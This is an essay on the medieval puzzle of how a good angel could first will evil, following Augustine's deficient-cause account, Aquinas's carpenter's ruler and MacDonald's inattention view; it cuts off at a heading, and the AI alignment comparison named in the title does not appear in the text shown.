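# How a perfectly made angel could first will evil: Augustine, Anselm, Scotus and the comparison with AI alignment

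## Why a good angel's first sin is a problem

In traditional Christian teaching, God created every angel good, including the devil, who then turned against God and fell along with other angels. The Bible has little on this event, but medieval theologians wrote about it at length. Most of them worked from the version in the *Sentences*, a textbook by the twelfth-century theologian Peter Lombard. By the 1240s, every future master of theology had to lecture on the book. Hoffmann outlines the story in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* (2020), a history of the debate.

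According to Lombard, God made the angels together with the material world and gave them intellect, will and the power of free decision, some in a higher degree than others. For at least a short time, all of them were good and suffered nothing, but they were not yet completely happy because they did not see God directly. With their first free decision, some angels held to God out of love, and God confirmed them in goodness, so that they could no longer sin. Others sinned through pride and envy and could never will well again. Lucifer, the highest angel, sinned first, by wanting to be God's equal.

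Whether an angel ever sinned is a matter of faith, but whether one could have is, as Hoffmann points out, a question for philosophy, and people who do not believe in angels can still ask it. The first sin, which some authors call the primal sin, is the first evil act of will by any creature. Timpe, in *The Arbitrariness of the Primal Sin* (2013), treats the devil as a placeholder for whichever creature committed it. The familiar problem of evil is why a good God would allow wrongdoing. The first sin raises a different question, which is why the devil would choose evil, and Wood (2016) insists in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil* that the devil's choice is the one that needs justifying here.

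### Five claims that are hard to hold together

The puzzle comes from five claims, each of which a medieval theologian had strong reasons to accept.

1. God is good, and made everything other than God.
2. The angel who fell was good at the start: his nature, his mind and his will all worked as God intended.
3. Whatever the angel had, he had received from God.
4. An act of will comes either from what the agent already is or from nothing.
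5. The first sin was the angel's own fault, and God bears no blame for it.

In this debate, the will is the power by which a thinking being chooses something and sets out to get it. Hoffmann gives the example of a man scratching his beard without thinking, which is not an act of free will. If the man decides to shave the beard off, he uses his will.

The claim about receiving has a source in scripture. Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk, gave the puzzle its sharpest medieval form in his dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*. Dale Jacquette notes that the dialogue opens with a line from Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, "What do you have that you have not received?", which Anselm applies to the angels. Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop whose account of evil most later authors took as their starting point, had already extended the claim to the good angels' good will.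 In *City of God*, he warned against suggesting that this good will had existed alongside God from eternity, since God had made it too.

If the angel's first evil act of will came from what he already was, it came from a good nature, mind and will that God had given him. Then either goodness produced evil, or God had equipped him with something that would produce it. If the act came from nothing, God is not to blame, but it is hard to see how the angel was at fault, because the act looks like something that happened to him, like slipping on ice. Seeman (2025), in *Lucifer's disordered love and the first-person perspective*, states much the same dilemma for followers of Augustine: either Lucifer's fall is arbitrary or God created a flawed creature.

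The five claims do not formally contradict one another. Someone could hold that an act came from nothing and that the agent still deserves blame for it, but they would have to explain how, and much of the medieval literature consists of attempts to do so. Other authors attack the fourth claim, arguing that an agent can himself start something that his earlier state did not determine.

### The Manichaean way out, and evil as a lack

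The quickest solution is to drop the first claim. The Manichaeans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, believed that a good power and an evil power had both existed from the beginning, and that evil in the world comes from the evil power. They also posed a dilemma to Christians, which Timpe reports in a version about Adam. If God made Adam perfect, how could he fall? If God made him imperfect, why would a perfect God do that, and isn't God then responsible for the fall? Augustine belonged to the sect for nine years, in large part because he could not see how else to reconcile evil with God's existence. After leaving, he still asked where an angel's evil will could have come from if a good creator had made the whole angel.

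No Christian author could accept a second, uncreated power, since that would deny that God made everything. Augustine rules it out in Book XII of the *City of God*, which a modern anthology reprints as *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*. He argues that the good and the bad angels have the same nature and the same maker, and differ only in what they will and desire. He also argues that no being can have a nature contrary to God's, because God is existence in the fullest degree and the only contrary of existence is non-existence.

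Augustine argues that evil is a privation, the lack of a good that a thing ought to have, rather than a power or something God made. His example is blindness. Being unable to see is a defect in an eye, because sight belongs to an eye's nature, but not in a stone. In the same way, the angel's turning from God is a fault only because his nature was good enough for closeness to God to belong to it.

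Readers have long found it a little too convenient to treat evil as only a privation, or absence, of good. Williams's *Be Anxious for Nothing* sets out two objections that Anselm gives to the student in his dialogue. One could just as well call good the privation of evil, and if the word "evil" stands for nothing, hearing it should not frighten anyone. Even a reader who accepts the doctrine can ask how the absence came about, as a landlord can ask why the rent wasn't paid. Medieval authors would call this a question about the efficient cause, meaning whatever brings a thing about by doing something, as a baker brings about a loaf. Augustine denied that the evil will has an efficient cause, arguing by regress that any earlier evil will that caused it would itself have been the first.

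### Why an angel makes a better test case than a human being

Nearly every sin has an earlier sin among its causes. Timpe imagines a glutton called Gene, who eats a whole carton of ice cream and then, knowing better, goes back to the freezer for more. Part of the explanation is the gluttonous character Gene has built up over years, so we learn little from his case about how a will can first go wrong.

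Aristotle, whose theory of action Latin scholars took up from the 1220s, explained bad conduct in three ways. Wrongdoers are in some sense ignorant of the good, passions can interfere with practical thinking, and a poor upbringing can leave a person with habits that distort the sense of what is worth pursuing. As Hoffmann observes, none of these explanations applies to the angel in the Christian story, who is not ignorant, has no body and so no bodily passions, and has had no time to acquire habits. Aristotle also thought that the universe had no beginning, so on his view evil had always existed and there was no first case to explain. Christians believed that everyone had started out good, so they had to explain how evil began.

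Adam and Eve are a less useful example, because in the traditional story a creature that had already fallen tempted them. The first angel to sin had no tempter. Timpe quotes the philosopher Scott MacDonald, who describes the first evil as appearing "against a backdrop of utter goodness". He also quotes Katherin Rogers, a specialist on Anselm, who argues that Anselm wrote about the devil because he wanted a pure instance of choice, free from the competing desires that people acquire over years of living.

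Hoffmann compares the medieval use of angels to the thought experiments of present-day philosophers. An angel's first choice involves only thinking and willing, so if a theory of free will cannot explain it, the theory's defenders cannot blame some other factor. Theologians fought over the subject. When the church condemned 219 philosophical propositions in 1277, more than a sixth of them concerned angels, which the philosophers called "intelligences".

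A good angel's first sin is hard to explain because the case leaves out everything that would complicate the choice, and those same things would help to explain it. But the angels in Lombard's story did not yet see God directly. An author could use this lack to explain the fall without finding a defect in God's work.

### Why "pride" and "free will" do not settle the matter

Most Christian writers have said that the devil fell because he was proud, and Augustine quotes scripture in support: "pride is the beginning of sin." Wood replies that this redescribes the problem and pushes it back a step. Even if the devil loved himself more than God, we still need to explain how an angel with a sound mind came to think that he, a finite creature, deserved more love than his perfectly good maker. Similarly, if a bookkeeper who had never shown any interest in money emptied the company's account, saying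 that he did it out of greed would not explain how he became greedy.

The angel's free will does not explain its first sin either. As Timpe says, freedom might explain why evil was possible, but not why a creature with no moral stain actually willed it.

Philosophers also mean different things by freedom. On the compatibilist view, a choice can be free even if prior causes settle it. A woman who orders coffee because she likes it, and whom nobody forces, orders it freely even if her tastes made the order certain. Libertarians about free will require that nothing prior to the choice settle it. For them, the woman was free only if she could have ordered tea with exactly the same tastes, thoughts and past. Hoffmann distinguishes two conditions that medieval authors had in mind. The first is that the act come from the agent's own intellect and will, and the second is that the agent have alternatives.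 Most of these authors thought that an act could be free in a broad sense without alternatives, as with the good angels who can no longer sin, but that moral responsibility requires alternatives.

Compatibilists and libertarians each have trouble explaining the devil's fall. If his desires settled his choice, as a compatibilist may allow, then the choice traces back to whoever gave him those desires. A libertarian can avoid making God responsible by holding that nothing settled the choice, but can then say little about why this angel fell and another did not. Authors of the period do not always fit these modern labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), scholars disagree about how to classify Augustine and Aquinas, but John Duns Scotus, the Franciscan who wrote around 1300, was the staunchest medieval defender of a strongly libertarian view.

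Grace makes the difficulty worse. Grace is help from God that goes beyond what a creature's own nature supplies and that the creature has no right to demand. Augustine and Anselm both held that an angel needed such a gift, which they called perseverance, to keep his good will to the end. But if some angels fell because they lacked this gift, God may be responsible, since he is the one who gives it.

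### The hard problem and the harder problem

Wood thinks that the literature has conflated two questions. One, which he calls the hard problem, is how the devil's choice could be free and morally significant, an act of his own for which he deserves blame. If the devil's desires and dispositions determined his will, a sinful choice would require a sinful desire, and God had given him every desire he started with. If they did not determine it, he chose evil although all his desires were good, which Wood says looks like very bad moral luck. The hard problem is a version of the ordinary puzzle about free will, and Wood thinks that the ordinary solutions are available for it.

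The harder problem is how the choice could be subjectively rational, meaning that it made sense from the devil's own point of view. Wood imagines a rich benefactor who offers a man a choice between a huge sum of money, with no strings attached, and a jump from a twenty-storey window. If the man jumped, nobody would be satisfied with the explanation that he was free to do so, or that he "just wanted the window more". The devil's case is less extreme, because he may have chosen a real good, so Wood changes the example to a choice between the fortune and a really nice piece of cake.

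A man who takes a cake instead of a fortune has chosen something worth having, and he may have wanted both. But he surely wanted the fortune far more, and if he did not, that itself needs explaining. "He wanted the cake" would explain his choice if the alternative had been ice cream. The angel's alternative was obedience to God, whom the theologians regarded as the source of all value, so any rival good should have seemed trivial in comparison.

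The strength of the comparison with choosing a cake over a fortune depends on how clearly the angel saw his two options. Anyone can see that a fortune is worth more than a cake, but Seeman argues that Lucifer was aware of his own goodness from the inside and of God's only as another's, so the lesser good could seem more vivid to him.

Barnwell (2017), in *The 'harder problem' of the devil's fall is still a problem*, doubts that there are two problems. He thinks that any attempt to solve the harder one, including Wood's economic model of preferences, reduces to the hard one. Even if he is right, the distinction is useful for testing answers, because an author can show that nothing outside the devil caused his choice, and so clear God of blame, without explaining why a sane and happy creature would have made it.

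### The works in order of date

The debate spans about nine centuries, and several of the dates are approximate. Anselm wrote his dialogue while still at the abbey of Bec in Normandy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury (1033—1109)*, and Seeman dates it to the early 1080s.

| Date | Author | Work |
|---|---|---|
| c. 400 | Augustine (354–430) | *Confessions* |
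| finished c. 427 | Augustine | *City of God*, with the discussion of the evil will in Book XII |
| c. 1080–1086 | Anselm (1033–1109) | *On the Fall of the Devil* |
| mid-twelfth century | Peter Lombard | *Sentences* |
| c. 1265–1274 | Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) | *Summa Theologiae* and the disputed questions *On Evil* |
| c. 1300 | John Duns Scotus (1265/66–1308) | lectures on Lombard's *Sentences* |

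## Augustine on the evil will and its deficient cause

Augustine's main discussion of the first sin fills four short chapters of the *City of God*, XII.6 to XII.9. He thinks that being comes in degrees, and that a rational creature has more of it while it holds to God, who has it in full. The good angels held to God and are happy. The bad angels turned to themselves instead. They still existed, but with less being than before, which made them miserable. Augustine calls this turning pride. Earlier in Book XII he describes it as a bad trade, in which angels in love with their own power gave up a good that all of them shared, God himself, for a private one.

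He then asks what the efficient cause of their evil will was, and answers that it had none.

### The regress argument

He reaches that answer by elimination. Suppose that something made the first evil will evil. That thing either has a will or has none.

If whatever caused the first evil will has a good will, then a good will causes sin, which Augustine regards as absurd. If it has an evil will, we have to ask what made that will evil, and so on until we reach an evil will that no other will corrupted. That is the first evil will, whose cause he was asking about, so appealing to another evil will doesn't explain it.

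A Manichaean would say that the first evil will had always been evil. Augustine replies that a will has to belong to some being. If the evil will did that being no harm, it was not evil, since evil is damage to something good. If it did harm, the being had some good to lose, so the good nature came first and the evil will came later. This last step is weaker than the others. Blindness is Augustine's own example of a defect, and a person born blind never had any sight to lose. In the same way, a being could in principle have lacked from eternity a good it ought to have had. Christian readers already accepted on other grounds that the good nature came first.

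If the cause instead has no will at all, it cannot be superior to the angel, because a superior thing would surely have a good will. The same goes for an equal. The cause would then have to be something beneath the angel. But even the lowest earthly thing is good, with its own form and rank, and Augustine cannot see how a good thing could produce an evil will.

Augustine accepts that the evil will goes after something lower, but he says the turning itself makes the will evil, whatever it turns to. In XII.8 he gives everyday examples: gold is not to blame for a miser's avarice, applause for a boaster's vanity, or power for pride. Power is a good thing, but the proud soul loves it too much.

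All of this depends on the principle that a good thing never produces evil by doing what it does. The principle looks false outside the will, and Augustine himself remarks that the light of a fire hurts weak eyes. But light can hurt an eye without its owner's consent, and Augustine thinks nothing can corrupt a will that way. Whatever tempts a person must first have his consent, and that consent is already the evil will.

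### Two men who see the same beauty

Augustine illustrates the point about consent with two men who are alike in body and mind and who see the same beautiful body. One wants to enjoy it unlawfully, and the other keeps his will in check. Neither the beauty nor the first man's flesh or temperament made his will evil, since the other man saw the same beauty and has the same flesh and temperament. An evil spirit's secret suggestion cannot explain it either, because the man still had to consent, and Augustine supposes that the spirit tempts both men with equal force. The only remaining difference is that the first man was willing to fall.

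Whatever the two men have in common cannot explain why only one of them has an evil will. Augustine has stipulated that they have everything else in common, so he concludes that, however closely we look, we will find nothing that caused that man's will to be evil.

The example shows a little less than this. If a drug works partly by chance, it may cure only one of two patients who are exactly alike, yet it still cured that patient. In the same way, the beauty or the evil spirit might have contributed to the first man's fall without making it certain. Augustine can fairly conclude that nothing in the situation guaranteed the fall. This may be all he needs, since only a cause that left the man no choice would clearly excuse him.

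The example also assumes that two men who are alike in every respect, in the same situation, can choose differently. A libertarian accepts this. Someone who thinks that a person's desires settle his choices will reply that if the men chose differently, they must have differed in some way beforehand.

The only remaining possible cause is the man himself. Augustine agrees that the man corrupted his own will, and asks why he did it. Before the choice, the man was a good nature that God had made, so if his nature explains the evil will, good has produced evil. Augustine answers that the man did it because his will was made from nothing, not because it was a nature.

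### What a deficient cause is

In the next chapter, Augustine says that no one should look for an efficient cause of the evil will, because its cause is deficient. The Latin is a play on *efficiens* and *deficiens*, both formed from the verb for doing or making. A deficient cause is a falling short in an agent, which accounts for something missing from what the agent does and adds nothing to the world. A singer who runs out of breath and misses the last note of a phrase has produced the other notes, but has not produced the gap in the same way.

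For Augustine, an evil will is a gap of this kind. To begin to have one is to fall away from what has being in full to what has less of it. The angel who loves himself above God is still engaged in the real activity of loving, but his love stops short of where it ought to reach. In XII.8 Augustine makes the distinction within a single agent. Creatures have efficient causes so far as they have being and do good, and deficient causes so far as they fall short and do evil.

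Augustine compares looking for the cause of such a failing to trying to see darkness or hear silence. We know darkness only through the eyes and silence only through the ears, but we know them by not seeing and not hearing. In the same way, the mind knows a failing only by finding nothing there to understand. Augustine asks his readers not to seek from him what he knows that he does not know, and he quotes a psalm, "who can understand defects?" According to the magazine Commonweal, he takes the same view in at least three other places, one of which concerns Paul's remark in the letter to the Romans that he does not know what he does.

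The comparison proves less than Augustine wants, because an absence can be explained even though it can't be perceived. A room may be dark because the lamp ran out of oil, and a church may be silent because the organist went home. In such cases, the explanation is that whatever had been supplying the light or sound stopped doing so. If the angel's good will ceased in the same way, we need to ask what had been sustaining it. Augustine answers in XII.9 that God had.

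### Three ways to take the phrase

Augustine does not say exactly what sort of thing a deficient cause is, and his words allow at least three interpretations.

Augustine may mean that the evil will has no cause at all. "Deficient cause" would then be like "nobody" in "nobody is at the door", which does not describe a visitor. This reading fits his flat statement that there is no efficient cause, and his warning that all we can know here is that we cannot know. It also avoids making God a cause of the fall. But it makes the fall look like something that just happened in the angel.

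He may mean a cause that consists in an absence, as when plants die because nobody watered them. In XII.9 Augustine says that the will becomes evil by defecting from God, and that the cause of this defection is itself deficient. Several modern readers suggest what was absent. In *Augustine on the Origin and Progress of Evil*, Burns (1988) says that the angels first failed to maintain the knowledge and love that God had given them, and then turned their attention to themselves. Scott MacDonald takes the absence to be a failure to attend to something that the angel knew. Anyone who gives such an account has to explain whether the absence was due to the angel or to God. If the angel let something lapse, that lapse was already the first failure, and the regress starts again from there. If God did not supply something, the blame moves towards God.

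Or he may mean only that whatever God makes from nothing can fail. Augustine says this explicitly at the start of XII.8. The ability to fail is always present in every creature and is not itself a failure, so it does not start the regress.

The chapters fit together best if we combine the first and third of these and say that the angel could fall because he was made from nothing, and that no further cause made him fall. But Augustine sometimes writes as if being made from nothing explained more than this, and critics object most to those passages.

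### Why being made from nothing is not enough

"Made from nothing" means that God made the angels neither out of himself nor out of material that already existed, not that nothingness is an ingredient of them. Augustine contrasts them with the Word, the second person of the Trinity, whom in Christian teaching God begot from himself and who therefore has God's unchanging nature. In Book XIV of the *City of God*, where he discusses Adam, he says that a fault can exist only in a nature created from nothing, not in one that God has begotten. This includes Adam, because the dust that formed his body was itself created from nothing, as was his soul.

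Augustine reasons that God has being of himself and cannot lose it, while a creature has only the being it has received and so can come to have more or less. An angel's good consists in holding to God. Because holding to God is something the angel does, he can stop, and if he does, he loses that good.

Being made from nothing explains how a flawless creature can fall, but not why one did. A wine glass is breakable because of what glass is, but that doesn't explain why one glass in a set of six is broken. Someone must have dropped it or knocked it over, and Augustine has ruled out anything of that kind in the angel's case. His own example of the two men counts against him. He argued that neither the beauty nor the flesh could explain why only one man fell, since both were the same for the two men. By the same rule, being made from nothing cannot explain the difference either, because it was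 true of both men, and of the angels who stayed loyal. When Augustine asks why the man corrupted his will and answers that the will was made from nothing, he explains only why the man could do it.

Augustine also argues that God is not at fault for making creatures that can fail. He holds that a creature that can be miserable is better than one that cannot, just as the eye is no worse than other parts of the body for being the only one that can go blind. A wretched rational creature still ranks above a stone. God could not have made a creature that was incapable of failing by its own nature, since only God has such a nature. But God could help some creatures reach a state in which they would never fall, and on this account he did.

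### The earlier answer in *On Free Choice of the Will*

Augustine had worked out much of this decades earlier in *De libero arbitrio* (*On Free Choice of the Will*), a dialogue with his friend Evodius about the origin of evil. In a passage Timpe quotes from the first book, Augustine holds that only the will can remove the mind from its rightful place in charge, and that all sins consist in neglecting eternal things and pursuing temporal ones.

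The second book explains why nobody can lose the highest good against their will, although we can lose most other goods that way. The sun sets or a cloud covers it, and even if a singer could go on forever, admirers would compete for the nearest seats. Augustine identifies truth and wisdom with God, and everyone can share in them without making room for anyone else or leaving less for the next person. So only a perverted will, one that loves lower things, can separate a person from them. If we apply this to the angels, it removes a motive that might have made sense of the fall, because Lucifer had nothing to gain by pushing the others aside.

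At the end of that book Augustine expects Evodius to ask where the will's turning away comes from. He replies that he does not know, since nobody can know what is nothing. He calls the turning a defective movement and says that every defect comes from nothing, yet the turning is in our power because it is voluntary. The third book compares it with the fall of a stone. Nobody blames the stone, which falls by its nature, but we blame a soul that gives in to the lower things that attract it, because it can hold back.

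The regress, the appeal to nothing and the admission of ignorance in the *City of God* therefore continue an old line of thought. The dialogue emphasizes each soul's power over its own movements. By the time of the *City of God*, Augustine had come to think that a good will is also God's gift, and in XII.9 he has to explain how God distributed it.

### Did the good angels receive more help?

Augustine holds that the evil will has no efficient cause, but he does not want to say the same of the good will, so he asks where the good angels got theirs. He rejects the possibility that they first existed without a good will and then produced it on their own, because they would then have made themselves better than God had made them. He adds a second argument, built like the regress. If they produced their good will without willing it, they did not really do it. If they willed it, their will was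 either bad or good. A bad will cannot produce a good one, and if their will was good, they already had what they were supposed to be producing. He concludes that God created the angels with a good will, making their nature and giving them grace in the same act.

For Augustine, God is the source of an angel's good will, but its evil will has no source other than the angel's own falling away.

Augustine offers two possible explanations for why some angels fell and others did not. Either those who fell had received less of the grace of divine love, or God created all the angels equally good, and while some fell through their evil will, the others were "more abundantly assisted" and became certain that they would never fall.

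On the first possibility, God made the two groups unequal before any of them had done anything, which brings back the difference that the example of the two men was meant to exclude. Had God given Lucifer as much grace as he gave the loyal angels, Lucifer might have stood. The fact that God owed grace to nobody may show that he was not unjust, but his decision would still explain who fell. Similarly, a man with one spare ticket does no wrong by giving it to one friend rather than another, but his choice is still the reason the other friend is outside.

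The second possibility depends on when the extra help came. If it came afterwards, as a reward for staying loyal, it did not cause the difference, and God had treated all the angels alike up to the decisive moment. But then nothing explains why some stayed loyal, and Augustine has just argued that angels cannot improve themselves. If the extra help is what kept them loyal, the others fell because they lacked it. The sentence in XII.9 can be read either way. In *On Rebuke and Grace*, written near the end of his life, Augustine favors the first reading. He says the loyal angels stood by their own free choice and earned the certainty that they would never fall.

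Augustine's last defence, in XII.9, is that the bad angels would not have fallen if they had been unwilling to. This is true, but it does not resolve the difficulty, because if God's help made the difference, the bad angels were willing to fall because they lacked that help. Anselm reversed this explanation, arguing that the devil lacked perseverance because he did not accept it.

### Chance, withheld help or mystery

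William Babcock, in *Augustine on Sin and Moral Agency* (1988), traces the difficulty of explaining the first evil will to Augustine's quarrel with the Manichaeans. Against them, Augustine insisted that a sin must be a free exercise of the agent's will, or it is not the agent's own act. During the 390s he became convinced that only the first human beings had sinned in this way, so his account depended on explaining how unambiguously good agents could come to will evil. Babcock concludes that the first evil will is then either a random outcome or the result of withheld grace, and that Augustine never repaired this flaw.

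The charge of randomness applies if the evil will has no cause at all. Augustine would protest that the fall was voluntary, and he says in XII.8 that a will cannot become evil unwillingly. This separates the fall from a hiccup or a stumble, but it shows only that the fall was an act of will. If nothing in the angel, or about him, led to this act rather than its opposite, it is hard to see what we would be blaming him for, beyond being the one in whom it occurred.

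Katherin Rogers argues for the other half of Babcock's alternative. Scholars usually distinguish an early Augustine, who stressed human freedom, from a late one, who held that God alone governs human destiny. They also distinguish freedom before the fall from freedom after it. Rogers (2004), in *Augustine's compatibilism*, accepts these distinctions but finds the same compatibilism in all his works on freedom, from first to last. Timpe quotes the argument she later built on this. She argues that, for Augustine, the created will chooses what it most desires. God supplied both the angel's desires and everything the angel could desire, so God controlled the choice and is responsible for the first evil.

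Timpe calls Rogers's reading of Augustine controversial, and the chapters contain evidence for and against it. XII.9 supports her, at least if the extra help is what kept the good angels loyal. XII.6 is harder to reconcile with her reading, because if desires settled choices, two men with the same body, mind and temptation would have wanted and done the same thing. A defender of her reading could say that the example compares only what the men are like by nature and leaves out the help that God gives one and not the other. Augustine does not say this in XII.6, but it would make the two chapters consistent.

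Jesse Couenhoven also reads Augustine as a compatibilist, and thinks that in his later work Augustine stopped defending God by appeal to free will. A compatibilist Augustine can reply to Babcock that the fall was no accident, because it expressed what the angel loved, and we are answerable for what we love wherever that love came from. This explains why the angel is guilty, but it does not clear God, since two agents can be responsible for the same thing. God must therefore be defended on the ground that he had a good reason to allow the fall. In *Book XIV*, Augustine says that God foresaw Adam's sin and permits evils in order to show what good use he can make of them. Readers who find that reason adequate can accept Couenhoven's interpretation, but doing so means giving up the claim that God had no part in who fell, which Augustine seems to have meant the regress argument to protect.

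Robert Brown's *The first evil will must be incomprehensible* (1978) recommends giving up the search for an explanation. It criticizes Augustine, who admits in XII.7 that no one can know the cause of the evil will but also offers pride, creation from nothing and, in XII.9, unequal help from God as explanations. There is a good reason for Brown's "must". If we could point to something that made the fall intelligible, we would have to ask where that thing came from, and in a world that contained only God and his good creatures, it could only have come from God.

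Willows, in *Augustine the Origin of Evil and the Mystery of Free Will*, agrees with Brown that inexplicability is the best of Augustine's answers, but thinks Augustine gave the wrong reason for it. Augustine ties the mystery to the nature of evil, arguing that the evil will is a defect and that there is nothing in a defect to understand. Willows places the mystery in the human will as such, whether it chooses well or badly. He draws on the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who holds that every available account of free will is flawed and that free will must therefore be a mystery. This is partly an improvement, because it avoids the weak comparison with darkness and leaves Augustine no worse off than anyone else who believes in free choice.

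Willows's account also changes Augustine's view more than it may appear to. Augustine thought he could explain the good angels' good will, since God had given it to them, but on Willows's account their loyalty is as mysterious as the devil's revolt. The account also does little to solve the problem Wood calls the harder one. If every free choice is a mystery, so is the choice of the man who takes the fortune, yet we find only the choice of the man who takes the cake baffling.

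## Sin as a failure to attend to what one knows

A man's choice of a cake over a fortune is baffling if he has both in mind. If he knows about the money but is not thinking of it, he may choose the cake for ordinary reasons. Aquinas used this kind of idea in *On Evil* to explain what Augustine's deficient cause consists in. Seven centuries later, Scott MacDonald built a detailed account of the first sin on a similar idea, which he found in Augustine.

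### Aquinas and the carpenter's ruler

Aquinas argues that good can cause evil in two ways. It can do so by accident, as fire destroys water although it tends only to spread its own form. It can also do so by being deficient, as a weakness in the semen produces a deformed child. In *The Cause Of Evil*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, he adds that when natural things go wrong by deficiency, something was already wrong in the agent or in the material it worked on. If the will worked this way, the angel's first bad choice would require an earlier evil in the angel, and Augustine's regress would start.

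Aquinas uses the example of a carpenter to show that the will is different. The carpenter ought to use a ruler to cut a piece of wood straight, but he cuts without it, so the cut comes out crooked. He did nothing wrong by not using the ruler before he started cutting, since a carpenter doesn't have to hold one all the time. He went wrong when he began to cut without it.

The Latin word *regula* means both a ruler and a rule. In human affairs, the rule is reason and God's law, and a good choice conforms to it as a good cut follows the ruler's edge. Someone who isn't thinking of the rule has done nothing wrong yet, because nobody can think of it all the time or is obliged to. The fault begins when he chooses without considering it.

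Aquinas considers an objection to this. Suppose the will lacks something before it sins. If it ought to have that thing, the lack is already an evil, and the angel has been punished before committing any fault. If it need not have it, no evil should follow, just as a stone is no worse for being unable to see. Aquinas replies that the same lack can be innocent at first and a fault later. Before the choice, the absence of the rule from the agent's thoughts is a mere absence, like the stone's lack of sight. Once he acts, he ought to attend to the rule, so the absence is now a fault. Similarly, a driver may shut his eyes in a parked car, but he is at fault if he pulls out into the road with them still shut.

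On this account, the deficient cause is the will's not using a rule it could have used. Aquinas thinks Augustine compared this cause to silence and darkness because it is only an absence. The account goes further than Augustine's appeal to creation from nothing, because Aquinas says that only an actual failing, not the capacity to fail, is a sufficient cause of evil. Being a creature still matters, because a creature's rule lies outside it. God is his own rule, so he cannot act without it, just as a carpenter whose hand was the ruler could not cut crookedly.

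Aquinas says we need not look for a cause when the carpenter leaves the ruler on the bench, since the will's freedom to act or not to act is enough to explain it. Like Augustine, he stops the search for causes, but he stops one step earlier, at an omission that is not yet evil. If that uncaused omission is innocent, nobody has to explain how evil got into a good creature before its first bad choice.

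### What the angel left out of account

The carpenter is human and can get tired or hurry. Aquinas applies the idea to angels in another question of the *Summa Theologiae*, available in English as New Advent's *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*. He distinguishes two kinds of sin. In the first, a person chooses something bad in itself, such as adultery. This always involves some error, since the adulterer's passion or habit makes the act look good to him at that moment. The angel could not have sinned this way, because he had no passions or bad habits to mislead him.

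But a person can also choose something good and go about it wrongly, like someone who prays without heeding the order the Church has established for prayer. This kind of sin requires only what the translation calls "absence of consideration" of things the agent ought to consider, not ignorance. The angel sinned in this way by seeking his own good without regard to the rule of God's will.

The good in question was the angel's own final happiness. God had made him to want it, so wanting it was not wrong. But he wanted to reach it by his own natural power, when it can come only as a gift of God's grace. He did not want to be God's equal, since he knew that this was impossible and that no creature can want to become a different kind of thing, any more than an ass can want to be a horse.

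Aquinas's earlier *Summa contra Gentiles* (*Of God and His Creatures* in one English version) explains how an angel with a flawless nature could still sin. Every being with a will naturally wants its own well-being and cannot want the opposite. God cannot want his own good too much or rank it wrongly, because it is the final end of everything. An angel's own good ranks below a higher good that is not part of his nature, and it is left to his will to keep the two in that order. The same chapter concludes that the first sinner was probably the highest angel, because an angel would have rested in his own goodness only if it was very great.

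### MacDonald's careless angel

MacDonald set out his account in "Primal Sin" (1998), which Timpe quotes at length. MacDonald wanted to answer Babcock's charge that Augustine had turned the first sin into a random event. He acknowledges that he extends Augustine's ideas beyond what he can claim to have found in the texts.

MacDonald begins with the ordinary view that people act on their beliefs and desires. The angel saw some created good, perhaps his own excellence, and wanted it because it was worth wanting. That desire is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he preferred the created good to God. MacDonald thinks no one could look "the greater good squarely in the face" and knowingly prefer the lesser, which he calls naked irrationality. The angel also can't have been ignorant that God is the highest good, because ignorance would excuse him.

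MacDonald therefore needs an angel who has the knowledge but does not use it. He reasons that, since the fall was a sin, the angel could have guarded against it, and asks how. His answer is that the angel could have paid attention to his knowledge that God is the highest good, which gave him a reason to love God above everything else. If he had, he would have seen that rationality required him to love God in this way. But he left this knowledge out of his deliberation and chose the lesser good for the reasons that made it attractive. MacDonald calls the fault "a kind of carelessness in practical reasoning", meaning reasoning about what to do.

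His everyday example, which Wood reports, is a father who has agreed to take his children to the park but goes for coffee with a colleague instead, because he fails to attend to his promise. He still knows about the promise, and he doesn't think coffee matters more than his children. We understand why he went, since coffee with a colleague is pleasant, but we also think he should have remembered.

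If the angel was like this father, MacDonald can answer the problem that Wood calls the harder one, because the choice made sense to the angel given what he was attending to. But Stewart Goetz, another philosopher of free will, argues that if Adam and Eve attended only to their reason for eating the fruit, they formed the intention to take it by default and never chose to take it. By the same reasoning, the father did not choose coffee over his children, because he never compared them. If the angel never compared himself with God, he did not prefer himself to God either, yet Christian writers have usually meant that he did when they said he fell through pride. MacDonald could reply that the angel did choose the lesser good, and that the disorder lay in choosing it with no thought of the greater. This would still make the sin closer to negligence than to revolt.

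### Does a failure to attend need an explanation?

MacDonald foresees the complaint that he has only replaced a choice that nobody can explain with a lapse of attention that nobody can explain. He answers that the complaint falsely assumes that a sin must be explicable "right down to the bottom" in terms of the sinner's reasons and motives. We act for reasons, so we can ask for the reason behind an act, but failing to attend to something is not, strictly speaking, an act. The angel's choice had a motive and his lapse was not something he did, so MacDonald concludes that none of the angel's acts is left unmotivated.

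MacDonald is right that lapses don't have motives. If we found out that the father had been dreading the trip to the park, we would begin to doubt that it had slipped his mind. But a lapse can still have a cause. The father may have slept badly, or the colleague may have caught him in the middle of a phone call, and either would help to explain why he did not think of his promise. MacDonald's reply rules out asking what the angel hoped to gain by not attending, but not asking how the lapse came about, and the causes we would normally cite are all missing from the angel's case.

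Timpe objects that we are responsible for some omissions and not others. His glutton, Gene, now eats homemade pistachio ice cream every night. If nobody has ever taught Gene about nutrition, he is not at fault for failing to consider his health. If he knows that half a cup contains 343 calories, and knows what sugar can do to him, but gives it no thought, we may hold him responsible for that omission. But part of our reason might be that he has trained himself not to notice such considerations, which the angel had no time to do.

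Timpe asks whether the angel could have attended to what he knew. If he could not, the fault seems to lie with whoever designed his mind. If he could have but did not, that failure is still inexplicable, and Timpe concludes that MacDonald's account is no less arbitrary than those that leave the choice itself unexplained.

MacDonald has to accept that the angel could have attended to what it knew. But he replaces a strange mystery with a more familiar one, since everyone has at some point failed to think of something they knew.

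If the will controlled attention, the lapse would be the angel's own doing. Brian Leftow, a philosopher of religion, suggested to Timpe that MacDonald's account works this way. But if a bad act of will caused the lapse, that act would have been the first sin, and MacDonald denies that there was such an act. Aquinas can say that the will controls attention without starting a regress, because he holds that failing to attend is not a sin until the agent acts.

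### Can a flawless mind overlook the most important thing it knows?

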